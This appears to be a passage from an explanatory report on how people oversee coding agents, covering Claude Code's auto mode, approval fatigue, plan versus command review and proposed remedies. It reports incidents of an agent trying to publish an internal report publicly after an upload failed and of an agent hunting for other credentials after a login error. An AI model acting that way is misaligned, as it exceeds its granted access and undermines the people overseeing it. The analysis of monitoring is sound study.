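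Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

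Whether the automatic check adds oversight also depends on how much users reviewed before. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. For these users, the check adds oversight because it replaces little or no review. For someone who reads every command carefully, switching to it is arguably a step backwards, according to the engineering post. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

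In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't make people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In the formula, restricting access reduces the loss from a bad action instead of raising the hit rate, so it helps even when every reviewer fails. However, it also rules out any job that needs the access.

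According to the announcement, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging into a project). If the whole difference came from no longer waiting for approval, manual approval would reduce output by a fifth relative to auto mode. But these teams chose the mode, and they may already have been faster or had more routine work to hand over. Pull request counts also don't measure the size or quality of the changes. The figure is some evidence that approval prompts can slow work noticeably, but it can't be used to estimate the capability tax.

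### Reading plans and clicking through commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 99.9% were harmless. The experiment is better evidence of careless approval because it measured what people did when a command was plainly dangerous.

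Plans are easier to judge than commands because they are in ordinary language, so the user doesn't need to work out what a line of code would do to a server. She probably also has opinions about the approach, and the agent presents the plan before most of the work has begun.

These rates suggest that people give a plan much more thought than a command. The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing her mind or thinking of something she prefers. People also don't necessarily exert most of their control through plans. In a job with one plan and 60 permission prompts, these rates would produce an average of 0.4 rejected plans and 1.8 refused commands.

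Approving a plan can create false confidence about the later steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, but an agent can depart from its plan. In one incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the automatic check blocked. A reviewer of the original plan would have had no reason to expect this, because Claude tried it only after an error partway through the job.

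### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

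The same users interrupted it more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted, and the median is about 45 seconds.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee agents. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next step. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If that is right, oversight has fallen less than the drop in approvals suggests. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

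But the study doesn't show that the experienced users supervised well. It has no count of the mistakes they missed, so an interruption rate of 9% could mean that they caught nearly everything or very little. The reasons for interrupting, as classified by Claude, are also mixed:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped to consult people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
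| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the same shares apply to experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in only about three of every 100 turns. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate those from small adjustments.

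Experienced users may intervene less often overall than new users. If a new user saw ten prompts per turn and refused 3% of them, she would stop at least one action in about 26% of turns, nearly three times as often as an experienced user interrupts. Interruptions also usually come after the agent has started, which may be too late if the action can't be undone.

Several other explanations fit the data. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Because the agent asked for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting. People who had bad experiences may have given up before their 750th session, leaving a group that trusts the agent more. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people may not be able to supervise agents this way in fields where checking the work takes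 as much expertise as doing it.

Two further results in the study can support either reading. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Among outside developers who build agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so people are less involved in the tasks where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

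### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent can need fewer approvals if it asks only when it is unsure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In the off-switch game, a robot gains most from asking when it is uncertain and the person is reliable, so asking more on hard tasks is a good sign.

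Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this, because Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and a feature that makes it plan before acting may affect the count. Most of its stops had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was choosing between approaches, and only 11% were requests for approval.

An agent also can't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of Claude's stops, but the incident log described in the engineering post includes a case in which an agent hit a login error and, instead of asking, searched files and settings for other credentials it could use. The agent was trying to finish the job and may have seen nothing to clarify.

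Whether an agent asks questions depends on its disposition more directly than an external check does. A corrigible agent that recognizes its own uncertainty can save people a lot of time by asking selectively. But if an agent wanted to avoid correction, its silence would look the same as confidence, so a company can't use the number of questions as its only evidence that the agent is under control.

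People still direct coding agents much more than approval figures suggest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88%, a person steered or contributed to the work.

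The 88% figure measures how much people were involved, not whether they needed to be. A researcher who gives a third instruction out of habit moves a change into the 88%, and one who gives a single instruction may still review the result carefully. The figure does show that taking people out of most coding work at DeepMind would remove guidance as well as delay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The two companies counted different things, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's agents need less steering.

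### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues would blame poor approvals in large part on the design of the agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent gradually weakens the attention, judgment and skill that supervision requires. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step as an expert would, foreseeing its consequences and keeping track of a plan that may change. The agent also produces more text than she can read, and organizes it around its own processing instead of what she needs to know.

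On this view, the 13.6% depends on the kind of prompt people were given and is not a fixed human limit. The plan figures somewhat support this, since people who reject few commands seem to engage much more when the agent gives them something they can evaluate. The testers' lower hit rate after 50 prompts also fits approval fatigue. Neither result shows a lasting loss of ability, because the experiment didn't test anyone again after a rest.

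Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for both the developers who build agents and the organizations that use them:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make people think at important moments | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's; a prompt asks what assumption an approval rests on |
| Ask for fewer and better decisions | Set limits within which the agent can act alone; let people review related actions together; use automatic checks where no judgment is needed |
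| Measure the quality of review | Watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same; plant known errors |
| Maintain skills | Have people regularly do the work without AI; teach them which errors to expect |
| Limit fatigue | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs between reviewers |
| Improve incentives | Keep reviewers separate from people who benefit from approval; drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny |

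The position paper acknowledges that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure, and that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance. It draws on other people's research and doesn't test these remedies on people supervising agents.

By this formula, a question that makes the reviewer stop and think is most likely to be worth its cost when a larger share of the reviewed actions are dangerous. Suppose the question adds £2 to the cost of a review. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the question would have to raise the hit rate by 20 percentage points to pay for itself. In the earlier example of an automatic filter, 0.8% of the selected actions were dangerous, so a rise of 2.5 points would be enough. Asking the question before every command would slow the agent a great deal, and answering it might become routine.

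Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as the work unfolds, while a search engine only returns results to evaluate. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Anthropic's usage data show that people change their habits, but not whether experienced users have learned to supervise better or now accept more risk.

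Neither side thinks a person should approve every action, and automatic checks are among the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose. The two sides differ in how much weight they give to what happens to the person once these checks handle routine decisions. In auto mode, a user may read no commands for an hour and then have to take over approvals because the check has blocked the agent three times in a row for trying something classified as dangerous. She would know little about what the agent had done before then. Anthropic's experiment planted its dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts, so it didn't measure how well people decide in that situation.
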